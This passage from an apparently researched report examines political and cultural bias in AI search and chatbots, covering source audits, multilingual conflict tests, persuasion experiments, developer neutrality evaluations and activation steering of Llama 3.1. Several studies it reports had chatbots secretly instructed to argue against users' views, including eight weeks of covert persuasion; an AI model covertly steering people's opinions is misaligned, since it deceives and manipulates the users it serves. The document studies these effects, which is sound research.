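A hedge can tell readers that a concept is contested. "Buddhism is a religion, though some people would call it a philosophy" mentions a dispute that "Buddhism is a religion and philosophy" leaves out. The researchers overstate the contrast when they write that search preserves confident language, because words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in Overviews. Overviews use short sentences and bullet points, which leave less room for both hedges and confident words. The baseline is a chatbot that doesn't search, so the comparison doesn't show that AI answers hedge less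 than the web pages they replace.

The researchers then examined how much of each answer came from each source. They broke 2,200 answers into separate statements, about 16 per answer, and split the cited pages into passages of about 100 words. Another model estimated the probability that each passage supported each statement. To score a source, they took the highest probability among its passages for each statement and averaged these over all the statements.

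In Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for sources in the same answer, pages with negative language scored 14 points below it, and Wikipedia scored 5 points above it. So an Overview can cite a Reddit thread but draw most of its content from Wikipedia. If the same happens with critical essays, an answer about liberalism might link to critics of liberalism without explaining their objections.

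Part of this pattern comes from scoring each page by its best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages. When the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead, the apparent disadvantage of short pages in Overviews shrank from 22 points to 1. They don't report the same check for forums or negative pages, which may have low scores partly because they are short.

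Somewhat reassuringly, both GPT-4o-mini and Overviews drew on their sources slightly more evenly for religion and politics than on average. But the study didn't measure ideology, so it can't show whether the material left out came from one political side.

### Baidu and Google in Chinese and English

AI search can give similar answers in two languages, at least to factual questions, even when it draws on almost entirely separate sets of websites. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 real English queries, translated them into Chinese, and ran both versions on Google and Baidu, China's leading search engine, in June and July 2026. Google wrote an AI overview for about 97% of the queries in each language. Baidu wrote one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, too few for further comparison.

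| Comparison | Jaccard overlap of all sites cited | Typical similarity of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google in Chinese and Google in English | 0.034 | 0.79 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in Chinese | 0.032 | 0.81 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in English | 0.008 | 0.70 |

The overlap figures for Baidu exaggerate how much its sources differ from Google's, because Baidu cited only 443 different sites and Google cited 2,843 in Chinese. Even if Google had cited all of Baidu's sites, the overlap would have been only 0.16. Google actually cited 103 of them, or 23%. By contrast, only 7% of the sites that Google cited in English also appeared in its Chinese overviews.

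Baidu relied heavily on a few sites, many of them its own. One site accounted for 27% of its citations, and Baidu's online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, was among the most cited. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, likewise found that both Baidu and Google steered people with health questions towards their own platforms. A Chinese speaker who asks about democracy could therefore get a definition from a different company's encyclopedia depending on which search engine they use.

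The similarity scores need more caution. Li and colleagues used an embedding model to compare the answers, but the model detects a shared subject much better than a disagreement. It also processed only the first 128 tokens of each answer, and the researchers give no baseline score for pairs of unrelated answers.

The queries were also mostly factual, such as what electromagnetic waves consist of. Correct answers to such questions should be alike in any language, so the audit doesn't show whether AI search would define liberalism similarly in Chinese and English. The researchers worked from Milan, so people in mainland China may see different results.

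### Which language a model believes

When pages in two languages contradict each other, a model usually gives one version and doesn't mention the other. Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested this in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, using 12 models and five languages (Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish). They inserted two conflicting sentences about an invented subject into a collection of news articles and gave the collection to each model. For example, an English article named John Delcroft as the original singer of the band Cinderfax, and a Chinese article named John Ashwren. They then asked the model who the singer was.

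OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave just one name in all 2,400 tests with about 1,000 words of text, and mentioned both names in only 13 of 2,400 tests with about 25,000 words. The researchers encouraged this by instructing the models to reply with only a full name. Without that instruction, the models detected more conflicts but still missed a large majority of them. The researchers also set the models to reason as little as possible. They cite other research in which leading models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when told to look for them.

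Östling and Kurfalı tested whether language affected the choice by swapping the languages of the two sentences and asking again. If a model chose whichever name was in English, Delcroft or Ashwren, it was following the language. Across the models, Russian lost to every other language, and Chinese tended to win in the longest texts. Many models also favoured the source that matched the prompting language, and GPT-5-nano hardly ever chose the Russian version unless the question was in Russian. The models could find the same facts in all-Russian collections, so poor Russian doesn't explain the result. Chinese and Western models had similar preferences, but those of the Chinese models were stronger.

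The paper concludes that something other than language, such as the names themselves, decided at least 90% of cases, but its description of the experiment implies that language had a much larger effect. With GPT-5-mini, language decided 97 cases between English and Russian, 93 of them in favour of English. The researchers compare the 97 with a maximum of 1,200, which is the number of paired tests for all ten pairs of languages combined. English and Russian account for 120 of those tests, so language decided about 81% of the cases for that pair, which was the most extreme one.

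An AI search tool that retrieves pages in several languages won't necessarily give them equal weight, which is a problem for Luo's suggestion that AI Overviews could bring together views from many languages. Someone who asks in Turkish about liberalism might get a Turkish page's account even if the system had also retrieved German and Russian ones. A model may handle conflicting definitions better than conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, such as a singer's name, because a good definition of democracy can include several views.

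### Search engines and chatbots before the 2024 elections

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of political balance. In the week before each of the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, the researchers entered neutral queries, such as "who should I vote for", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They asked similar questions of two chatbots, ChatGPT without web access and Microsoft's Copilot with it. Automated browsers ran the searches from five EU countries and 15 American counties.

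The researchers counted how often the results mentioned each political group and compared its share of the mentions with four benchmarks: an equal share for every group, the previous election's results, current polls, and the group's share of news coverage. For example, a group with 50% of the mentions but 20% in the polls is over-represented by 30 percentage points on the polling benchmark. None of these benchmarks is neutral, but a group that exceeds all four is over-represented whichever one is used.

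In Europe, radical-right parties and politicians had a larger share of mentions on Google than on all four measures. Their share was 30 points above their share in the polls, 32 points above their share of seats after the 2019 election and 17 points above their share of news coverage. Heavy news coverage therefore accounts for only part of the gap. The other search engines showed the same pattern. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the news did.

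The researchers counted mentions without measuring tone, so a headline that warns about the far right counts the same as a link to a far-right party's website. They argue that visibility affects votes whatever the tone. That may be true, but greater visibility is a different kind of bias from a favourable description. The result is compatible with the left-wing scores that models get on questionnaires, since a model can mention a party often and still give answers that oppose its positions.

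In the US, where the search engines mentioned both parties about equally often, the researchers looked at issues instead. They used surveys to find out which party's voters cared more about each issue. On Google, 83% of the issues mentioned mattered more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which mattered to most voters, the figure was 62%. The other three search engines were more balanced.

ChatGPT's choice of issues was closer than Google's to what voters as a whole considered important. But the evidence about American chatbot answers is limited. The researchers collected only 77 answers from both chatbots combined, compared with 2,903 pages of American search results. The answers came from four prompts, three of which were versions of the same question about the most important issues.

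Another weakness in the comparison between tools is that the researchers read only headlines and web addresses for search engines, but full answers for chatbots. A headline has room for one party or issue, often the most newsworthy one, while an answer of several paragraphs can list many. Chatbots could therefore look more balanced because the researchers read more of their text. The researchers also left out questions that a chatbot refused to answer. The study is good evidence that neutral searches gave the European far right extra visibility in 2024, but weak evidence that chatbots were fairer.

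### Which findings apply to "What is liberalism?"

The best evidence on breadth comes from another test by Kirsten and colleagues, which used 4,706 English queries, including questions about political topics such as immigration and religion. For each query, a model listed the main points in the material from all the systems, and the researchers calculated the share that each system mentioned. Google's first ten results covered 78% of the points on average, and the AI systems covered 71% to 78%. But each AI system shared only 60% to 68% of its points with Google's results.

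On the queries where the systems agreed least, Google's results covered 67% of the points, compared with 55% for Overviews and 48% for GPT-4o with optional search. Many of these queries were vague or ambiguous, such as "what is an example of inequality?". "What is liberalism?" is similarly ambiguous, so I expect a page of results to cover more of the rival meanings than an AI answer does. However, a reader has to look at all ten results to benefit.

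The researchers counted the points in each answer, not the sides it represented, so an answer that listed five arguments for free markets could score as well as one that covered the debate. They also used only the titles and extracts of Google's results, though someone who opens the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry will find far more about liberalism than any of these systems includes in an answer.

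Differences in sources and changes between runs appear with so many kinds of query that they very probably affect conceptual questions too. Disagreement is very probably also less visible in answers to these questions, because several pages are combined into one text. The exact overlap scores don't apply to conceptual questions, because they depend on the subject and on whether researchers compare pages or sites. The findings on the far right's visibility before the 2024 elections and the scarcity of Overviews on trending topics are about elections and news, so they give no reason to expect a slanted definition of Buddhism.

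No audit has shown that AI search defines political or religious ideas with more slant than Google's top-ranked pages do. The later audits used far more queries than Luo and colleagues' study but, like that study, did not compare AI definitions with the full text of those pages.

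## Do people come away with different beliefs from a chatbot than from a search page?

People usually come away with similar factual beliefs from a chatbot and a search page. In the most direct trial so far, people in the UK who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. But people seem to learn less deeply from a chatbot and to check its answers less, and a chatbot that argues for one side can change their minds. None of these experiments tested what people believe after reading a definition of liberalism or Buddhism, so they are only indirect evidence about conceptual questions.

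### Political facts

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

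Both groups ended up believing the true statements more and the false ones less. The researchers estimated this effect of research at 0.26 and the difference between the tools at 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they cite the fact that the range covers that whole zone as evidence of a negligible difference. The usual test of equivalence requires the range to fit inside the zone, so the trial found no sign of a difference but didn't show that the tools are equal. On these figures, research with a chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from a third less effective to 50% more effective than research with a search engine.

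Researching a topic also made people agree more with progressive opinions and less with conservative ones, again by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. A leftward shift after using a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot leans left, because a search engine may produce the same shift.

In a second trial, the researchers told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already thought, and neither instruction made a detectable difference. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the main analysis compared belief in true and false statements, not whether users moved towards that side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

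Search engines can mislead people too. In the first experiment of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, published in 2023, searching online about a false or misleading news story made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate it true. The increase for true stories was 7.2 points.

### An early test in India and Ireland

The two tools were much further apart in Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos's *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (2025). The study had 114 participants, 50 of them in India and 64 at an Irish university. They had up to two hours to look up LGBTQIA+ politicians, using either Google or a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. These are the numbers who got each answer right:

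| Politicians | ChatGPT | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India: state legislators | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| India: members of the national parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| India: village councillors | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Ireland: county councillors | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 |
| Ireland: members of the national parliament | 1 of 34 | 18 of 30 |
| Ireland: members of the European Parliament | 1 of 34 | 9 of 30 |
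| Ireland: prime ministers and their deputies | 8 of 34 | 18 of 30 |

Of the 22 wrong answers about Indian state legislators, 16 said that India had never elected an openly LGBTQIA+ state legislator, and the other six gave invented names.

The researchers then interviewed 23 of the participants. Only two of the 11 ChatGPT users had checked their answers, compared with ten of the 12 Google users. Some ChatGPT users accepted a false claim about a politician because it fitted what they already thought of that person. One Google user, who had got two of three answers right, thought they "could have saved one hour and not worried about the accuracy" with ChatGPT.

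The accuracy figures are out of date because GPT-3.5 answered from its training alone, whereas current chatbots can search the web. The difference in how people checked answers may still hold, but the evidence for it is thin. The interviewees were volunteers, and many of the Indian participants came from the researchers' own networks. Comparing several pages is also a normal part of using Google, whereas ChatGPT users had to check answers separately after the task, because its rules forbade other tools. Jacob and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for other models because they attribute it to people's trust, but they didn't test this.

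*When the source is a bot*, a more recent study, had the same people use both Google and Microsoft's Bing-Chat. Sixteen participants favoured information that confirmed their views with both tools. The "machine heuristic", a tendency to trust information because a machine produced it, was very visible only with the chatbot.

### Depth of learning

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from a language model's summary risked developing shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that this happens because a summary spares people the work of finding sources and putting them together.

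In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice that others had written after using either a chatbot or web search. The raters didn't know which tool each writer had used, but they found the advice based on a chatbot less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

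This doesn't contradict the British trial, which tested whether people could tell true statements from false ones. Someone who read a chatbot's answer on liberalism might recognise a correct definition as easily as someone who read five web pages, but be worse at explaining why liberals disagree about taxes.

Chatbot users may not notice what they have missed. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people answered complex questions about equally well with and without a chat feature. Many were very confident even when wrong, particularly when they had used the chat. In another experiment the paper describes, a chat interface improved immediate learning but not what people remembered later.

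### Questions that invite one answer

The user's wording can slant the results of either tool. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people to rate their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and to write a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In a similar study on foods that people had chosen themselves, only 8% said they had been trying to confirm their beliefs.

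The researchers then randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy were 1.39 standard deviations apart, a very large gap. The phrases weren't responsible, because in a check on the caffeine searches, people who saw identical results for different search terms ended up with similar beliefs.

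In another experiment, 774 people read answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same kinds of phrases:

| Topic | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's answers explicitly acknowledged the opposing view, but people's opinions still shifted in the direction the question leaned. The two columns come from separate experiments, so we can't use them to tell which tool has the stronger effect. But they show that a person who asks a chatbot for the drawbacks of socialism can end up with a worse opinion of socialism even if the chatbot has no political lean.

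Encouraging people to correct for their own narrow searches had little effect. Giving them broader results worked better, both in a search engine and in a chatbot that Leung and Urminsky built for the purpose.

### Slanted search pages and slanted podcasts

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 483 Americans considered a debated statement, such as "Obesity is a disease" or "Abortion should be legal". Each participant saw a page of search results before or after hearing an AI-generated podcast. The search results and the podcast favoured the statement, opposed it or were balanced. Participants rated their agreement from −3 to +3 at the start, between the two and at the end.

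About 41% of people had the same attitude at the end as at the start, whether or not they heard the podcast first. The paper reports that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more, but the figure it cites from its statistical model describes attitudes at the start. In that model, order had no significant effect on later change. The two groups seem to have started with different opinions.

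People who began with a favourable podcast moved 0.64 points further towards the statement than people who began with a balanced one. An unfavourable podcast after the search page moved people 0.51 points further away from the statement. The slanted search pages had no clear effect in any of the four comparisons.

This fits the idea that a single spoken account persuades people more than a list of links does, but the podcasts also had a stronger slant. Every search page had five results for each side, and only their order changed, whereas a slanted podcast focused on the sources for one side. The pages also included a short AI overview, so they weren't just lists of links. Only two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, both only narrowly, so the result needs repeating.

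### Chatbots with a political lean

Models' scores on political questionnaires matter more if ordinary conversations with those models change people's opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with 1,523 Americans. For each of four topics, such as taxes and gun control, they randomly assigned each person to either a three-minute chat about a policy proposal or no chat. The chats used the models that had leaned furthest left or right on that topic in the team's earlier measurements.

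When the models discussed the proposal without instructions to take a side, they had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Secretly telling them to argue for one side increased the shift by 10.6 points. A model told to present both sides had about the same effect as no chat.

The paper also reports an average effect of 3.5 points across all the chats and describes it as at least as large as the effect of professional campaign advertising. That average comes entirely from the chats in which the models were told to argue, so it doesn't describe ordinary use.

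The lack of effect in ordinary chats could mean that the models hardly expressed their questionnaire positions, rather than that people resisted them. Those chats ended on the side the researchers expected only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when the models were told to argue.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A small slant might still add up over many conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided them into groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive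 conversation about basic income at the end.

During the first four weeks, the researchers had also paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it.

| What the chatbot did | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
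| Gave a favourable account of social media | 0.168 | Not relevant |
| Argued openly about basic income once | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure has a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support for the payment could be zero.

The effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. To estimate the effect on people who received an argument, the researchers divided the effect, 0.034, by 0.51, the increase in the share of people who received one. The result, about 0.07, is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation mentioning basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

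People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased, and less willing to continue using it.

### What a tilted definition might do

If a chatbot always answers "What is liberalism?" with Definition A, the market version, everyone who asks will read that slant. Many people in the covert group, by contrast, never received an argument. But the openly persuasive chatbot contradicted people's opinions and answered their objections, which a definition doesn't do.

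The social media conversations are the closest match, because people raised the subject and got a one-sided account of it. The effect was about half that of open persuasion and had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. A slightly biased definition is milder than an account written to be favourable, so it probably affects a reader's politics even less, perhaps too little to detect.

Its effect on what the reader thinks the word means could be much larger. Someone could read the market definition and come to believe that liberals oppose the welfare state, without changing their own opinion of it. These experiments measured attitudes to policies and belief in facts, so they would have missed such a change. People who ask for a definition often know little about the subject and may have no other account to compare it with.

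No published experiment appears to have tested whether people notice that a chatbot gives a different answer in another language, or whether they trust it less when they find out. There is some reason to think they would trust it less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, found that a short warning before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot made people harder to persuade. But someone who reads only Vietnamese can't easily find out that the English answer is different. Researchers could show bilingual readers both answers to "What is liberalism?", show other readers only one, and then ask everyone to explain the idea in their own words.

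## What would a fair answer be, and can models be made to give it?

For a contested concept such as liberalism, the fairest default answer probably names the main disagreements and explains how the word's meaning varies between countries. Some models can already set out both sides of American political disputes in as few as 30 words. But the neutrality tests published by OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate on American politics, so they don't show whether a model would describe liberalism equally fairly in Vietnamese. Researchers can also push a model's answers left or right by altering its internal activity, but this sometimes makes many of the answers useless.

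### One answer for everyone, or one for each language

Luo and colleagues criticised ChatGPT for giving an Anglo-American account in every language, and Google for showing each language community different material. A chatbot that avoids one of these faults can easily have the other.

A chatbot could answer "What is liberalism?" with Definition C, which mentions Locke and both camps on markets, in every language. The best argument for this is that people's access to knowledge shouldn't depend on the language they speak. Readers in Hanoi and Boston could discuss the same account, and critics would have only one to check. A government would also find it harder to change the definition of democracy for its own citizens alone, as Chinese state media seems to have done in Waight and colleagues' experiment. But whoever chose the account would be imposing it on everyone.

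The case for local answers is that the same word has different uses. In American politics, a "liberal" is usually someone on the centre-left, while the French "libéral" usually suggests support for free markets. A chatbot could therefore give these two invented answers:

- In English, to an American: "Liberalism is the belief that government should protect civil rights and help people through social programmes."
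- In French, translated here: "Liberalism is the belief that the state should leave individuals and markets as free as possible."

Each answer would help its reader follow the news. A French student who had read only the American definition would misunderstand a newspaper that called a politician "libéral". But neither reader would learn that the other meaning exists. A single French answer wouldn't suit all French speakers either, since politics in Dakar and Montreal differ from politics in Paris. And where a government controls the press, a local answer may mostly repeat the government's view.

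Another possibility is to let users choose. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured this in 2023 because "neutral" means different things to different people. That suits someone who already has a view, but not someone who doesn't know what the views are and asks what liberalism is for that reason.

### An answer that names the disagreement

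A chatbot could instead tell everyone about the rival meanings. Here is an invented example:

"Liberalism is a family of political ideas that give individual liberty a central place. Liberals disagree about what liberty requires. Some emphasise property and free markets, others education and social welfare, and others protection from arbitrary power. The word's meaning also varies by country. In the United States, 'liberal' usually describes people on the centre-left, while in France it suggests support for free markets. Socialists object that liberal rights mean little to people without money, and some religious conservatives object that liberalism weakens shared morals."

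This answer is 81 words long, about the length of the average AI Overview. The chatbot could put the local usage first in each language and keep the rest. It could also draw on French pages for the French usage and on Chinese pages for Chinese criticism, which would give readers arguments they couldn't find in their own language.

This answer still leaves out some views, such as those of critics of empire. Models may also be bad at the necessary research. When Östling and Kurfalı gave them conflicting facts in two languages, the models usually reported one version without mentioning the conflict. But this kind of answer comes closest to Gallie's standard, because it doesn't present one use of the word as the only one.

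One way to judge whether an answer is fair is to ask people whether it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it. Stray and colleagues tried this test on American policy disputes, and Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls the goal "maximum equal approval".

Suppose 90% of free-market liberals and 50% of social liberals approve of one draft, while 70% of each group approve of another. Both drafts average 70% approval, but Stray's rule favours the second.

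Stray rejects some simpler standards. A model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to stop them from changing their minds. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a writer can mislead people using only true facts.

A developer could extend the rule to languages by asking French, Chinese and Vietnamese readers whether the answer includes their understanding of liberalism. But readers can only notice that a view is missing if they have heard of it, so omitting an argument that censors have removed from public debate won't lower the approval rate.

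### What developers say they want

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier update encouraged models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

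OpenAI's Model Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with it.

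OpenAI's revised Model Spec doesn't clearly favour either uniform or local answers. It tells models to use context to work out what people want, and to follow relevant social norms. A developer could treat a question in Vietnamese as context that calls for a Vietnamese account, or could decide that giving one would be guessing what the reader wants to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

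Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to describe each side in terms that side would recognise and support. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow these standards, so two chatbots built on the same model could define liberalism differently.

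In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on ideological neutrality in the AI that the US government buys. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order was still controversial in June 2026, when Schaul reported fears among Democrats that AI could start to lean right. A nonpartisan standard can work for disputes between Democrats and Republicans, but it doesn't help a developer choose between rival accounts of Buddhism.

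### OpenAI's test with neutral and charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic, OpenAI wrote five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged question from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the US doesn't use the military.

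GPT-5 thinking, one of the models in the test, also served as the LLM judge. It looked for five faults:

- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others
- amplifying the user's political language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The most important fault in an answer to "What is liberalism?" is covering only one side. OpenAI counts this as a fault only when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one.

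The judge combined the faults into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote as a guide scored above zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

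OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company says the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political responses could therefore be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

The detailed results are for American English. OpenAI says "early results" suggest that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions, but it gives no figures. Even if the same five faults appear everywhere, they could be far more common in Arabic than in English, or favour a different side. The test also excludes web search, so it doesn't cover mistakes caused by which pages a chatbot chooses.

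### Anthropic's test with matched requests

In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 topics. The requests included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had given equally good help to both sides of each pair:

| Model | Even-handed |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
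| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Two models could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

The comparison slightly favours Claude, which was given a system prompt (instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may not reflect how even-handed ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

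A model can help both sides equally and still give one-sided answers. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in the test, but did so in only 46% of its responses. Leaving them out is reasonable when someone asks for a persuasive essay, but a person who asks for a definition of liberalism sees only that answer, not its counterpart.

Anthropic focused on US politics and did not assess international contexts. Amayuelas and colleagues partly filled that gap by applying the same method in 16 languages.

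### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026, Schaul tested six models for the Washington Post on questions such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The questions came from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning positions, right-leaning ones or both. These percentages come from Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*:

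| Developer or model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Gab's chatbot Arya, which the company markets as having conservative principles, rarely gave a purely right-leaning answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Trump's campaign against "woke" AI had not yet changed chatbots' general lean to the left.

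The OpenAI result, from GPT-5.5, is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that its models are nearly objective on neutral questions. OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings. The two tests used different models, questions and scoring. The Post also connected to the models directly and gave them its own short system prompt, so Claude, for example, didn't have Anthropic's usual instructions about balance.

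Anthropic objected that 30-word answers don't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The limit probably did make one-sided answers more common. But Gemini had the same limit, and Definition C covers both camps on markets in 31 words, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the one-sidedness.

Claude's 43% doesn't contradict its high score in Anthropic's test, either. A model could write equally good essays for and against single-payer healthcare but still recommend it when someone asks whether the US should adopt it. A developer therefore needs to test both the answers a model gives by default and the help it gives each side.

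The Post repeated each question five times and found that the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. However, the set of questions is small. The original study had 30, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and the published percentages fit that number, so each answer accounts for about three percentage points.

### When two sides mislead

Gemini gave both sides even when asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Giving both sides helps Gemini on a test that rewards balance, although many people would think worse of an answer that treats conquest as an open question.

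The same problem arises when the evidence strongly favors one answer. Mahayana is the dominant branch of Buddhism in Vietnam, so a chatbot that added "but others say Theravada" would be balanced but misleading. A beginner, unlike someone who already knows the subject, wouldn't know to ignore the false alternative.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier version of the Spec, includes the objection that institutions often present both sides because they don't want to look biased. The suggested remedy is to make models much more aware of the difference between facts and values. For example, a chatbot asked about liberalism can say without hedging that some liberals defend the welfare state, because that is a fact. Whether they are right depends partly on values, so a fair answer to that question should describe the disagreement.

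Many questions depend on both evidence and definitions. The answer to "Do free markets make people freer?" depends on evidence about what markets do and on what a person means by freedom. A good answer would explain which part of the dispute the evidence can settle.

Anthropic's rule of giving several perspectives only where there is no consensus avoids most false balance, but people in different countries agree on different things. Most people in one country may think a state should obviously be secular, while most people in another think the opposite. A developer who applies the rule has to decide whose consensus counts, and so must again choose between uniform and local answers.

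Americans seem to like neutral answers. In the original study, more than 10,000 people rated models' answers, and Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. This doesn't show that the neutral answers were more accurate.

### How steering works

Developers can change a model's answers through written instructions or further training. Training can have wide effects. When Weeber and colleagues used preference training in English, answers in four other languages also shifted. A third method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it.

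As a model processes text, its components produce long lists of numbers called activations. One kind of component, an attention head, passes information between the words in a text. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov and colleagues steered the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in four steps:

1. They ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts through the model and recorded what each attention head produced.
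2. They trained a simple classifier on each head to tell the two groups apart. The best one was right 90% of the time. They kept the 256 heads that separated the groups best, a quarter of the total.
3. For each of these heads, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the conservative average from the liberal one. This gave a direction, v, which they scaled to a length of 1.
4. As the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of v to the head's output to make the answer more liberal, or subtracted it to make the answer more conservative.

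The formula for the last step is:

new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here α is the strength of the steering, and σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. The formula includes σ because the same shift would be large for some heads and trivial for others.

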